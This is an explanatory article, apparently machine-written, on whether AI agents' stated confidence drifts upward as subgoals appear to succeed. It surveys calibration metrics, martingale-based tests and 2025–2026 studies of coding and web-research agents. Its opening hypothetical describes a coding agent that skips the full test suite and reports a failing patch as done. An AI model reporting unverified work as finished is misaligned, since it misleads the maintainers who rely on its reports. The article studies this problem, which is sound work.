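# Does an AI agent grow overconfident as its early subgoals succeed?

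## What it means for an agent's confidence to drift

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools, such as a web search or a command line, and reading the results. The agent's confidence while it works may help users judge how likely it is to finish the task correctly. Upward drift is a suspected fault in which the agent, after several steps that seem to go well, rates its chances higher than the facts warrant. It may then test its work less or stop asking for help. Drift needs a precise definition because some rise in confidence is rational as the agent successfully completes parts of a task, and because measurements of agents' behavior conflict.

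In a hypothetical case, a maintainer asks a coding agent to fix a login error. The agent reproduces the bug, finds the file responsible, edits it and runs the one test that covers the login page. The test passes. The agent submits the patch and reports that the job is done. It never runs the full test suite, where two tests of the password-reset page now fail.

An episode is the whole attempt, from the instruction to the final report. The harness is the software around the model, which runs the tool calls, keeps the context (the text the model reads at each step) and controls when the agent continues, stops or hands over. Subgoals are intermediate results that the task needs, such as the reproduced bug and the located file. An apparent success is a subgoal that looks achieved to the agent, whether or not it is, such as the repaired login. Verification is a step meant to check whether earlier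 work is right, and running the full suite would have been an example. Escalation means handing a decision or a doubt to a person or another overseer, as the agent would have done by asking the maintainer whether the change might affect password resets.

The story leaves out how confident the agent was. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, collected confidence estimates for real patches by asking a second agent, built on the same model, to estimate the chance of success. In one case the estimate was 72% before any code existed, 78% partway through and 92% for the finished patch. A reviewer told to look for bugs still gave 85%, but the patch failed. In another case, a change to the dark-mode settings of the qutebrowser web browser, the first estimate was 45%, with a correct note about the main risk. The estimate rose to 82% once the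 second agent saw a plausible patch, and that patch failed too. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, and the estimates didn't come from the agent doing the work, so the cases show what drift might look like but little about how common it is.

### Where the number comes from

The usual way to measure an agent's confidence is to ask the model for the probability that it will finish the task successfully. Its answer is called stated confidence. Asking adds about one line of output per step, according to the survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), and it works on commercial models that expose only text.

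A model's reported confidence depends partly on how the question is worded. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, put equivalent confidence questions to two models about the same fixed answers to 100 trivia questions. The scores moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a cut-off of 0.8. The sample is small, but rewording the question between an agent's steps could clearly produce a rise in measured confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) finds that models rate a multiple-choice answer higher when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it. This matters for agents because almost everything in an agent's record appears as its own work.

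We also need to specify whether an agent's confidence refers to its latest step, all its steps so far, or the final outcome. Confidence in the individual steps cannot simply be multiplied to get confidence in the outcome. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that both succeed if a single coin lands heads and both fail otherwise. A confidence of 0.5 in each step is correct. Multiplying the two gives 0.25, but the task succeeds half the time.

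A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), so anyone with access to these probabilities can see how probable the text it wrote was. This measures how expected the wording was in that context, which is different from how likely a command is to work. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced the answer. An agent's context grows at every step, so token scores at step 3 and step 30 may not be comparable.

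The third method is to run the task several times and count how often the results agree. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests all three methods on web-research agents and notes that agreement can't be measured mid-episode because it requires finished runs. Agreement also misses mistakes that the runs share. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, three further samples all agreed with four of one model's nine wrong answers and two of the other's eight. For actions, it is often unclear what counts as agreement, since two differently worded database queries can return the same rows.

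Drift is a change within an episode, which leaves stated confidence as the main instrument for studying it, faults and all.

### Calibration and ranking

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If an agent is well calibrated, 80% of the episodes it rates at 80% succeed. Discrimination is how well its confidence ranks successful episodes above failed ones. An agent can be good at one and bad at the other, as ten made-up episodes show.

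| Episode | Stated confidence | Outcome (1 = success) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.0025 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.9025 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.0225 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.7225 |
| 7 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.7225 |
| 8 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 |
| 10 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5625 |

The overconfidence gap is mean stated confidence minus the share of episodes that succeed. Here it is 0.86 − 0.40 = 0.46.

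Expected calibration error (ECE) is the absolute difference between mean confidence and success rate within each group of episodes with similar confidence, averaged across groups and weighted by group size. The four episodes at 0.95 succeed 75% of the time, a difference of 0.20. The three at 0.85 succeed a third of the time, a difference of 0.52, and the three at 0.75 never succeed, a difference of 0.75. ECE is therefore 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.52 + 0.3 × 0.75, or about 0.46. It equals the overconfidence gap because mean confidence exceeds the success rate in all three groups.

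The Brier score, the mean of the squared errors in the last column, is 0.41. Lower is better, and an agent that reported 0.40 every time would score 0.24.

AUROC, the standard measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. The success has higher confidence in 18 pairs, the two are tied in five, and the failure has higher confidence in one, so AUROC is 20.5/24, or about 0.85. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 1 is perfect.

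So this agent ranks its episodes well but is overconfident at every confidence level it uses. The agent that always says 0.40, by contrast, has zero calibration error but an AUROC of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence levels, so calibration can be corrected without changing it. Relabelling the three levels as 0.75, 0.33 and 0 would eliminate the calibration error and leave the AUROC at 0.85. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, report a similar result on real agent runs. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, a standard rescaling of last-step token confidence cut ECE from 0.424 to 0.139, while AUROC barely changed, from 0.614 to 0.610.

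A good AUROC is therefore no evidence against drift. Li and colleagues found a mean AUROC of 0.85 for the confidence their agents stated at the last step, while no signal they tested exceeded 0.60 halfway through. We can't tell from the 0.85 alone whether the agents were overconfident. ECE takes absolute values, which hides the direction of the error, so the right measure of drift is the signed gap between confidence and success rate.

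### Stated confidence and what the agent does

An agent's stated confidence may not be the belief that guides its actions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions and rate their confidence. The models then chose whether to send each answer to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC. Token probabilities showed no such difference. This suggests that stated confidence partly reflects how ready the model is to stand by its answer.

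A model's choices sometimes don't match its stated confidence. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. Answering is then worthwhile only if confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of ten. On very hard questions with penalties of ten or more, GPT-5-nano stated an average confidence of about 0.51. It should have declined most of them, yet the models in the study almost never declined. When the researchers used GPT-5-nano's stated confidence to apply the rule for it, its normalised score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, which shows that its stated confidence contained useful information it had not acted on.

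*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes something similar in one model that moved through a small grid of walls and doors. In three of the failures in the paper, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction but moved that way anyway. Three cases from one model show that this can happen, but they are weak evidence for any general claim.

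By contrast, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) found evidence that models do act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, they altered the internal activity of the model Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions at the low-confidence end and 7.0% at the high-confidence end. Models also adjusted when the prompt gave them an explicit confidence threshold for answering. One explanation consistent with both sets of results is that models can act on confidence when someone supplies the threshold, but are poor at working it out from how bad an error would be. An agent deciding whether to run the full test suite usually has to work it out. Apart from the grid world, though, these results come from question answering, so they may not apply to long tasks.

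Writing down a confidence number can also influence the agent. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, overwrote the confidence stated at faulty steps in maths solutions from four small open models. A tag of 10% led to more corrections later than a tag of 95%, by 3.7 to 22.5 percentage points depending on the model. When a step was already right, injected doubt made the models discard valid work. So a researcher who has an agent write down its confidence at every step may change the behaviour under study. Researchers can avoid this by asking a separate copy of the agent and keeping its reply out of the original's context.

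### Rising confidence, a widening gap and a cause

Someone who says that an agent "gets overconfident as it goes" might mean only that its confidence rises during an episode. This is easy to check by asking the agent the same question at several points in each episode and comparing the replies. But that comparison doesn't use the episodes' outcomes, so it can't show that the confidence is wrong. Suppose stated confidence rises from 0.60 after one subgoal to 0.80 after three, while the success rate of episodes that reach those points rises from 0.50 to 0.70. The agent is overconfident by 0.10 at both points, so its confidence has risen but has not drifted.

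A stronger claim is that the overconfidence gap grows. If the success share in that example had reached only 0.55, the gap would have grown from 0.10 to 0.25. To show that the gap grows, a study needs final outcomes for many episodes and must compute the gap separately at each point, using only the episodes that got that far. Lin and colleagues insist on separate calculations because early underconfidence can cancel later overconfidence in a pooled score.

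The gap between confidence and success can widen without any rise in confidence. In Theron's experiment, at the step where the first error occurred, the models still rated the chance that all their steps so far were right at 95% to 99.9%, on average, when their ratings should have fallen sharply. Lin and colleagues tested an actual agent, a 2024 open model answering 300 questions with a search tool. Its gap went from −0.166 at step 1 to +0.320 at step 6. Combined with the success rates, those figures imply an average stated confidence of about 0.49 at the first step and 0.45 at the sixth. The gap grew because the later average covered a different set of episodes. Of the 201 that took exactly three steps, 77% succeeded; only 15 reached the six-step limit, and 13% of those succeeded. The late overconfidence is real, but it reflects hard questions producing long episodes at least as much as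 any change in how the model judges its chances.

Upward drift here means that the gap grows as apparent successes accumulate, so a study has to count successes and not just steps. Even then, it has not shown that early success *causes* the growth. Easy tasks produce both early successes and high confidence, and a longer context or more steps might raise confidence by themselves. To test the cause, an experiment could make two copies of the episode with the half-finished login patch, keeping the code, step count and record length the same, but showing a string of successes in only one copy's record. Over many tasks, with the records assigned at random, a difference in stated confidence would be the effect of the displayed successes. If both copies then succeeded equally often, that effect would widen the gap.

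The behavioural claim, that the agent checks or escalates less after things go well, is separate from all of this. Logs of tool calls and requests for help can show a decline without any confidence readings. But an agent may also stop testing because its budget is nearly gone or because little remains to test, so attributing the decline to earlier success again requires varying the record of earlier success while holding the remaining work fixed. Confidence and checking may also change independently. An agent might grow surer and test as much as before because its harness forces it to, or test less with its stated confidence unchanged. To show that confidence is the link, a study would have to change the confidence itself, much as Kumaran and colleagues did inside Gemma, and then count the checks.

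## How confidence should change when subgoals succeed

To tell whether an agent's confidence rises too much, we need to know how much it should rise, which can be calculated exactly in a few simple cases. The quantity to track is the probability, at each step, that the episode will eventually succeed given the full history so far. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses this probability as its target. Rating each step as right or wrong works less well because a long task usually has many valid routes, and several actions may be right at the same point.

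### A chain of subgoals

Suppose a task has n subgoals, each succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and the task fails if any subgoal fails. The chance of finishing is pⁿ at the start. After k successes, n − k subgoals remain, so the chance is pⁿ⁻ᵏ. With ten subgoals and p = 0.9, it rises from 0.35 to 0.59 after five successes and 0.90 after nine. It rises because fewer subgoals remain, even though the agent hasn't become any better at the task. An agent whose confidence matched these values would be right at every point.

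An agent on an unfamiliar task doesn't know p, its chance of completing each subgoal. A standard model treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first (a uniform prior). The chance of finishing all n subgoals is then the average of pⁿ over those values, which is 1/(n + 1), or 0.09 for ten subgoals. A run of k successes makes high values of p more plausible, because such runs are more common when p is high. The chance of finishing becomes the average of pⁿ divided by the average of pᵏ, or (k + 1)/(n + 1). After the first five of ten subgoals succeed, that is 6/11, or 0.55.

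So the correct confidence grows by a factor of 6 here, compared with 1.7 when p is known. Each success leaves one fewer subgoal to complete and is also evidence that the remaining subgoals are easy. A jump in stated confidence from 0.09 to 0.55 after five successes is correct if the agent's tasks range evenly from hopeless to trivial, though a researcher who saw it might suspect a fault.

The order of difficulty matters too. Passing a subgoal that had probability q of succeeding multiplies the chance of finishing by 1/q, so an easy success should raise confidence very little. If the first five subgoals each succeed 99% of the time and the last five each succeed about 82% of the time, the chance of finishing is again 0.35 at the start, but only 0.37 after five successes. An agent that assumed all ten subgoals were equally hard would estimate 0.59. In the login example, reproducing the bug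 and finding the right file may have been easy subgoals of this kind.

### Averaging over every episode

Confidence should climb like this only in episodes where subgoals keep succeeding. In the ten-subgoal chain with p = 0.9, confidence should start at 0.349. The first subgoal succeeds with probability 0.9, which should raise confidence to 0.387, and fails with probability 0.1, which should lower it to zero. The average of the two, weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 0.9⁹, or 0.349 again.

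A calibrated reasoner's expected next confidence equals its present confidence, which is called the martingale property. An agent that expected to be more confident in ten minutes would already have a reason to be more confident now. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), which uses a robot's chance of success as a training reward, proves this property in a few lines. Present confidence is the average outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure) over all the ways the episode could continue. Confidence after the next step is the same average over the continuations that remain. Averaging that later confidence over everything that might happen next gives the present confidence.

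In 1,000 such episodes, about 590 are intact after five subgoals, and the agent's confidence in each should be 0.59. Its confidence in the other 410 should be zero, so the mean is 0.35, the same as at the start. After nine subgoals, about 387 are intact, confidence in each should be 0.90, and the mean is still 0.35. But averaging over only the intact episodes gives 0.35 at the start, 0.59 after five subgoals, and 0.90 after nine. A plot of mean confidence against the number of subgoals passed will therefore rise steeply even for a perfectly calibrated agent, because the failed episodes have dropped out of the average.

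*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) describes the same pattern with a politician who wins an election only by getting through every remaining week without a gaffe. With three weeks left and an even chance of a gaffe each week, an observer's belief in a win starts at 1/8. It rises to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1 as each week passes without a gaffe, and falls to zero at the first gaffe. Averaged over all the ways the campaign might go, the observer's belief stays at 1/8.

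Selection can also work in the opposite direction when a researcher counts steps rather than subgoals. The longest episodes of Lin and colleagues' search agent, for example, mostly failed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* sets out separate measures because a single pooled score mixes real foresight with the effects of depth and difficulty.

Suppose the agent is rational except that it starts out too confident, believing that p is 0.95 when it is really 0.9. Its confidence starts at 0.60 and, if every subgoal succeeds, rises to 0.77 after five subgoals and 0.95 after nine. But subgoals fail more often than it expects, so its mean confidence over all episodes falls from 0.60 to 0.46 after five subgoals and 0.37 after nine, and ends at the true success rate of 0.35. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2021) prove a general version of this result in *Information Validates the Prior*. If Anne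 and Bob start with different estimates, then under fairly standard conditions Anne expects better information to move Bob's estimate, on average, toward her initial one. So if Anne's estimate is right and Bob is overconfident, better information should lower Bob's estimate on average. A rise in the agent's mean confidence over all episodes therefore needs another explanation, such as initial confidence that was too low or a mistake in how the agent learns from events.

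Among intact episodes, the gap between confidence and success can shrink or grow as subgoals succeed. For this optimistic agent, it shrinks over the ten subgoals, from 0.25 at the start to 0.18 after five and 0.05 after nine. On a chain of 30 subgoals with the same two rates, it first grows, from 0.17 at the start to 0.26 when 13 subgoals remain. This growth counts as upward drift, but the agent hasn't drawn a wrong conclusion from its successes. It had the wrong rate from the start, and the full effect of that error appeared only later. As on the shorter chain, its mean confidence over all episodes falls.

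### When subgoals only appear to succeed

All of this assumes that the agent can tell whether a subgoal has succeeded, and often it can't. In an illustration with invented numbers, each of ten subgoals is sound with probability 0.9, and a check follows each one. The check always passes sound work but also passes bad work half the time, and a failed check ends the episode.

If each subgoal is sound with probability 0.9, and the check passes every sound subgoal and half of the unsound ones, a subgoal passes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. One that has passed is sound with probability 0.9/0.95, or 0.947. After k passes, the probability that all ten subgoals are sound is 0.947ᵏ × 0.9¹⁰⁻ᵏ. This is 0.45 after five passes and 0.55 after nine, while an agent that treats every pass as proof would estimate 0.59 and 0.90. After ten passes, that agent is certain of success, but the probability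 that all ten subgoals are sound is 0.58.

The gap in this example grows from zero to 0.14, 0.35 and finally 0.42. To produce this upward drift, the agent only has to treat a pass on a weak check as proof that the subgoal succeeded. It doesn't need anything like pride or excitement. Each pass justifies multiplying its confidence by 1/0.95, but the agent multiplies by 1/0.9, and the error compounds. If a check passed everything, a pass would justify no increase in confidence.

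If the agent also has to learn p from the results, its error grows. With the same uniform prior and weak check as before, its confidence should be 0.28 after five passes and 0.45 after nine. If it takes the passes at face value, its confidence is 0.55 and 0.91 instead, because it now overrates both its finished work and its chances on the remaining work.

Real tasks differ from the example in both directions. A bad early edit often breaks something later, which would lower the agent's confidence before the end. But the checks may share a blind spot, as they would if none of them tested the password-reset page. Suppose the checks pass everything on half of all tasks and are perfect on the other half. Each check still passes half of all bad work overall, but the correct confidence after nine passes is 0.50 rather than 0.55.

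Confidence readings from episodes still under way can't distinguish the agent that trusts weak checks from a calibrated agent with sound checks, because both say exactly the same thing after every pass. The success rate can, and so can the average over all episodes:

| Agent | Confidence after nine passes | Success rate of those episodes | Mean confidence over all episodes, start to ninth subgoal |
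|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated, sound checks | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.35 to 0.35 |
| Starts too optimistic, sound checks | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.37 |
| Takes weak checks at face value | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.35 to 0.57 |

### Looking for bias without knowing outcomes

The rise from 0.35 to 0.57 in the last row violates the martingale property, and a researcher could detect the violation before learning how any episode ended. The simplest test is to check whether the average change in confidence per step, over all episodes, differs from zero. This works only if the abandoned and failed episodes stay in the data, with their confidence at or near zero.

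Augenblick and Rabin devised a different test, which checks whether beliefs move too much. For a confidence c, they define uncertainty as c(1 − c), which is largest at 0.5 and zero at 0 or 1. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in c. They show that a rational reasoner's expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence the reasoner receives. Large changes in confidence should therefore, on average, come with a large fall in uncertainty.

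In their example, a person watches two fair coin tosses and judges the chance that both land heads, like a chain of two subgoals with p = 0.5. The belief starts at 0.25. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0, for a movement of 0.0625. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 0.5 and then goes to either 0 or 1, for a total movement of 0.3125. The average is 0.1875, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75. By the same rule, movement in the ten-subgoal chain should average 0.23 per episode.

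When confidence goes from c to c′, movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2c − 1)(c − c′). The first factor is fixed before the step and the second averages zero under the martingale property, so the product also averages zero. Excess movement therefore means that confidence tends to move back toward 0.5, and too little movement means that it tends to move toward the nearer extreme.

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 volunteers' forecasts of 291 geopolitical events and found that the forecasts moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified. They also tested a baseball website that estimates a team's chance of winning from how often teams in the same position won past games, much as a harness might compare an agent with its own past episodes. Although those estimates were based on real frequencies, they still moved about 7% too little.

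Excess movement is an awkward measure of upward drift, though, because a steady upward push counts as excess while confidence is below 0.5 and as a shortfall once it is above. For the agent that trusts weak checks, the two cancel almost exactly over the first seven subgoals. Augenblick and Rabin's simulations with 100 sequences of beliefs show a similar weakness. The excess-movement test detected overreaction to evidence 62% of the time, compared with 3% for a test of the average change in belief. But when the simulated people updated correctly from a wrong starting belief, 0.6 instead of 0.5, the excess-movement test detected the error only 6% of the time, about the rate of false alarms, compared with 52% for the average-change test. Augenblick and Rabin expect the average-change test to do better against a bias that always pushes toward one particular outcome, as upward drift does.

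### The Martingale Score

A third test is already widely used on language models. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, fit a straight line that predicts the change in a belief from its current level: Δb = β₁b + β₀ + ε, where ε is the leftover error. The score is the slope, β₁. A rational reasoner scores zero, because its current belief doesn't predict which way the next change will go. A positive score means high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones to fall further, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

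The illustrative agent that trusts weak checks would score a slope of +0.056, because its confidence rises at each subgoal by an average of 5.6% of its current value. The one that starts too optimistic would score −0.053. But a researcher who left out the failed episodes would get +0.11 for a perfectly calibrated agent. And if an agent's confidence rose by 0.05 at every step regardless of its level, the slope would be zero, because all of the drift would be in the intercept, β₀, which is not part of the score.

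He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on three kinds of question: forecasts from Metaculus and Polymarket, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a machine-learning conference would accept a paper. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. They were given either no system prompt or one that urged them to doubt or defend their first view. GPT-4o then read the reasoning and rated the belief expressed at each step.

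With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and question type had positive scores. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for opinions. At a score of 0.037, a belief of 0.9 gains about 0.015 more per reasoning step than a belief of 0.5 does. This small difference can add up over many steps. A prompt to think critically barely helped, with an average score of 0.072 compared with 0.075 for no prompt. On forecasts, setups with scores further from zero made worse predictions. For paper decisions alone, He and colleagues couldn't show that link, which they attributed to noise in the decisions.

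The belief measurements may be biased. The judge saw all the reasoning steps in one list, with instructions to rate each from what had appeared up to that point. If the conclusion influenced its ratings of earlier steps even slightly, those ratings would lean toward the conclusion, and this alone would produce a positive score. Two human raters agreed fairly well with the judge (correlations of 0.88 and 0.72), but on only 20 and 18 problems. The models were also reasoning without new evidence between steps, whereas an agent reads a result after almost every action.

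### When evidence does arrive

*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports both tests on models that received new data. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, planned experiments such as choosing ingredients for a chemical reaction. They did this over ten rounds and saw the results of each round before planning the next. Another model read their reasoning and estimated how likely the five models thought each ingredient was to be in the best recipe.

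The models showed the reverse of entrenchment, changing their beliefs more than the data justified. Movement was too high and the slope was negative for every model in every dataset the researchers could analyse, whether or not the prompt named the chemicals. The first update was about three times as large as later ones, as data replaced the models' prior beliefs. The researchers found much the same pattern when they inferred beliefs from the models' choices, without reading their reasoning.

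The study also corrects a flaw in both tests. Measurements of belief always contain error, and belief usually appears to fall after a reading that is too high by chance. This lowers the slope and adds twice the variance of the error to movement at every step, so a rational agent appears to overreact. Akke and colleagues simulated a perfectly rational agent with noisy readings and got a slope of −0.035. Their corrected slope, which uses the reading from one step earlier because its error doesn't affect the latest change, was 0.002. The correction assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated, which might not hold if a judge keeps misreading a model in the same way.

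Noise matters at least as much for stated confidence. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, the agent writes its confidence in a tag at each step, and a missing or malformed tag counts as 0.5. One missing tag between two readings of 0.9 would add 0.32 to the measured movement, more than the ten-subgoal chain should produce in a whole episode. Such noise can't explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found, since independent errors lower the slope.

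The two studies may not conflict. Models seem to become more fixed in their views when they reason without new data, and they overreact to new data when it arrives. A working agent does both, so it could overreact to a passing test and then grow still more confident as it reasons before the next one. This is a conjecture, because neither study examined beliefs about the chance of finishing a task. Akke and colleagues measured beliefs about ingredients, and overreaction of that sort would make confidence fall too far after bad news as well as rise too far after good news.

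In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with all their earlier answers in view, and measured the probability of each option. Because the models received no outside evidence, these probabilities should have stayed the same on average. With Llama on a commonsense question, they shifted noticeably over about the first five answers and then settled. So a model's beliefs can move in a predictable direction just because it has read its own output, and an agent's context contains a lot of such output.

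Putting a few separately drawn answers into the prompt before the sequence began reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model so that its early probabilities matched its later ones. But steadier beliefs weren't always better calibrated. On one commonsense benchmark, five starting answers reduced the drift in Llama's answers but raised its calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. Fine-tuning combined with five starting answers lowered the error to 0.067, compared with 0.107 when the researchers asked the model only once. Kim and colleagues conclude that the martingale property is necessary for sound probabilistic reasoning but doesn't guarantee calibration.

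These biases might fade as models improve. Atkinson (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models from five families came closer to following Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Those were base models, which lack the later training that turns a model into an assistant, so the result may not carry over to agents. Akke and colleagues still measured overreaction in frontier models of 2026.

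### What such tests miss

An agent that reports 0.9 confidence at every step of every episode passes all these tests, because its confidence never moves. Augenblick and Rabin point out that a person can also pass while ignoring some of the evidence, or while holding beliefs that would be right for a different process from the one they are watching. A researcher can catch many of these cases by adding the known outcome to the end of each sequence as a final belief of 0 or 1, as Augenblick and Rabin did for their forecasters. The agent stuck at 0.9 would then show a large average drop at the last step. But a researcher who has the outcomes can compute the overconfidence gap directly.

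Failing a test doesn't prove miscalibration either. Someone who forgets all but the latest piece of evidence can be well calibrated at every moment. But their beliefs keep swinging back and forth without settling, so they clearly fail the excess-movement test.

A single episode is also weak evidence of overconfidence. If a task has hundreds of tiny risks that together give an even chance of failure, a rational agent's confidence will rise from 50% to 100% in half of all episodes, in steps too small to notice, and this would look like growing complacency. Even large rises can be ordinary. In Kaddour and colleagues' dark-mode case, confidence rose from 45% to 82%. A calibrated estimate that starts at 45% has to average 45% across all such episodes, so it can reach 82% in at most 0.45/0.82 of them, or 55%. An unbiased agent could therefore show a rise that large in about half of its episodes.

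## Confidence measured step by step during agent tasks

A calibrated agent's confidence, averaged over all its episodes, should stay level from the first step to the last. Three studies have tracked real agents' confidence through their tasks, two on coding and one on web research. Average confidence rose for some models and fell for others. The studies measured confidence in different ways, which explains at least some of the difference in results.

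### Whether average confidence rises

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran ten models on 499 tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark in which an agent must fix a reported issue in a code repository. They allowed the agent up to 70 tool calls per task. After each call, they told it how many calls it had used and asked how likely it was to resolve the issue with the calls it had left. After the agent submitted its fix, they asked how likely the fix was to be right. Five of the models were Claude models from Anthropic and five were from OpenAI, with GPT-5.1 counted twice, once with reasoning off and once with it on.

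Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident, on average, as it worked, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents got to know each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the experiment, became substantially less overconfident. The reasoning models did no better than the others, and some did worse.

The rise in the Sonnet models' mean confidence is good evidence of a real bias because every average covers all 499 tasks. If an agent finished before its 70th call, the researchers carried its last estimate forward to the later steps. In contrast, the later averages for Lin and colleagues' search agent covered only the longer and harder episodes. Since the success rate over the 499 tasks is fixed, any rise in mean confidence widens the overconfidence gap by the same amount. A bad starting estimate can't be the whole explanation, because an overconfident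 agent's average confidence should fall as it learns.

Because the last estimate from each finished run was carried forward unchanged, any late movement in the average, such as at the 50th call, came from runs that were still going.

Kaddour and colleagues found the opposite pattern using a second agent to make the estimates. Three models attempted 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of larger changes that averaged 107 lines across about four files. The second agent gave estimates at five points. Before the attempt, it could read the task and the code but couldn't run anything. At 25%, 50% and 75% of the first agent's steps, it read the record of the run so far. At the end, it received the finished patch and could explore the patched code. The table gives the mean estimates, with AUROC in brackets.

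| Model | Success rate | Before | 25% of run | 50% of run | 75% of run | Finished patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 67% (0.53) | 63% (0.51) | 47% (0.53) | 73% (0.58) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 87% (0.49) | 80% (0.64) | 67% (0.64) | 77% (0.51) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 58% (0.62) | 37% (0.52) | 17% (0.52) | 61% (0.55) |

Mean confidence fell at every checkpoint during the run for all three models. It fell in 71% of the GPT runs and 97% of the Claude runs. The overconfidence gap shrank from 32 points to 12 for GPT and from 65 to 45 for Gemini, while Claude went from 31 points overconfident to 10 points underconfident. Taken alone, these three columns show confidence drifting downward as the run progressed.

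The estimates were high again when the same models looked at the finished patches, so any doubt they had about the unfinished work had mostly disappeared. Claude's mean estimate was 61%, which is 44 points above its estimate at the 75% mark and more than twice the success rate. Across all models and all the ways of asking, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful tasks were below 30%.

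The third set of figures is harder to use because it's unclear which runs they cover. Li and colleagues report that the mean confidence of their web-research agents was 77% halfway through a run and 65% at the end, with a success rate of 30.77%. This looks like a moderate fall from a very overconfident start. However, the success rates given for the paper's three benchmarks are 32%, 50% and 34%, all higher than 30.77%, so the figures must cover some narrower set of runs.

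They also fit poorly with another result in the same paper. In correct runs, confidence at the final step was 15 points higher than its mean over the first 70% of the run, and in incorrect runs it was 6 points lower. If 31% of runs succeed, these changes average out to a rise of about half a point (0.31 × 15 − 0.69 × 6). Confidence could also have fallen by 12 points since the midpoint only if it was much higher at the midpoint than during the rest of the first 70%. That is possible, but the two results more likely cover different runs or come from different prompts.

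Another problem is that the 77% may not measure the agent's confidence in its final answer. In the main experiment, the agent estimated how likely each tool call was to find relevant information. An agent can reasonably be 77% sure that a search will find something useful while having a much lower chance of answering the question correctly. If the 77% came from these estimates, subtracting the success rate from it doesn't measure overconfidence. The figures from Li and colleagues are therefore weak evidence on whether confidence in the outcome rises or falls, although their results on ranking are more useful.

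### Whether confidence becomes more informative

Barkan and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well Sonnet models' confidence separated the runs that would succeed from those that would fail. AUROC rose over the early steps, then dropped below its starting value, although the evidence an agent collects as it works should improve it. The models quickly gained confidence on the tasks they went on to solve, but they also slowly gained confidence on the tasks they went on to fail.

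A calibrated agent's confidence should not rise on average in runs that will fail, but the Sonnet models' confidence did. When a calibrated agent's confidence is c, it fails with probability 1 − c. Its mean confidence over the failing runs is therefore the average of c(1 − c) over all runs, divided by the failure rate. The failure rate is fixed, and c(1 − c) is Augenblick and Rabin's measure of uncertainty, which never grows on average for a rational reasoner, so mean confidence over the failing runs shouldn't grow either.

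Several Sonnet models ranked their runs significantly better when the final message asked them to reflect on the submitted fix. Most of the OpenAI models improved gradually as they worked, but GPT-5.1 with reasoning on did not. But only four of the ten models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and GPT-5.1 without reasoning) ranked their runs significantly better at the end than after their first tool call.

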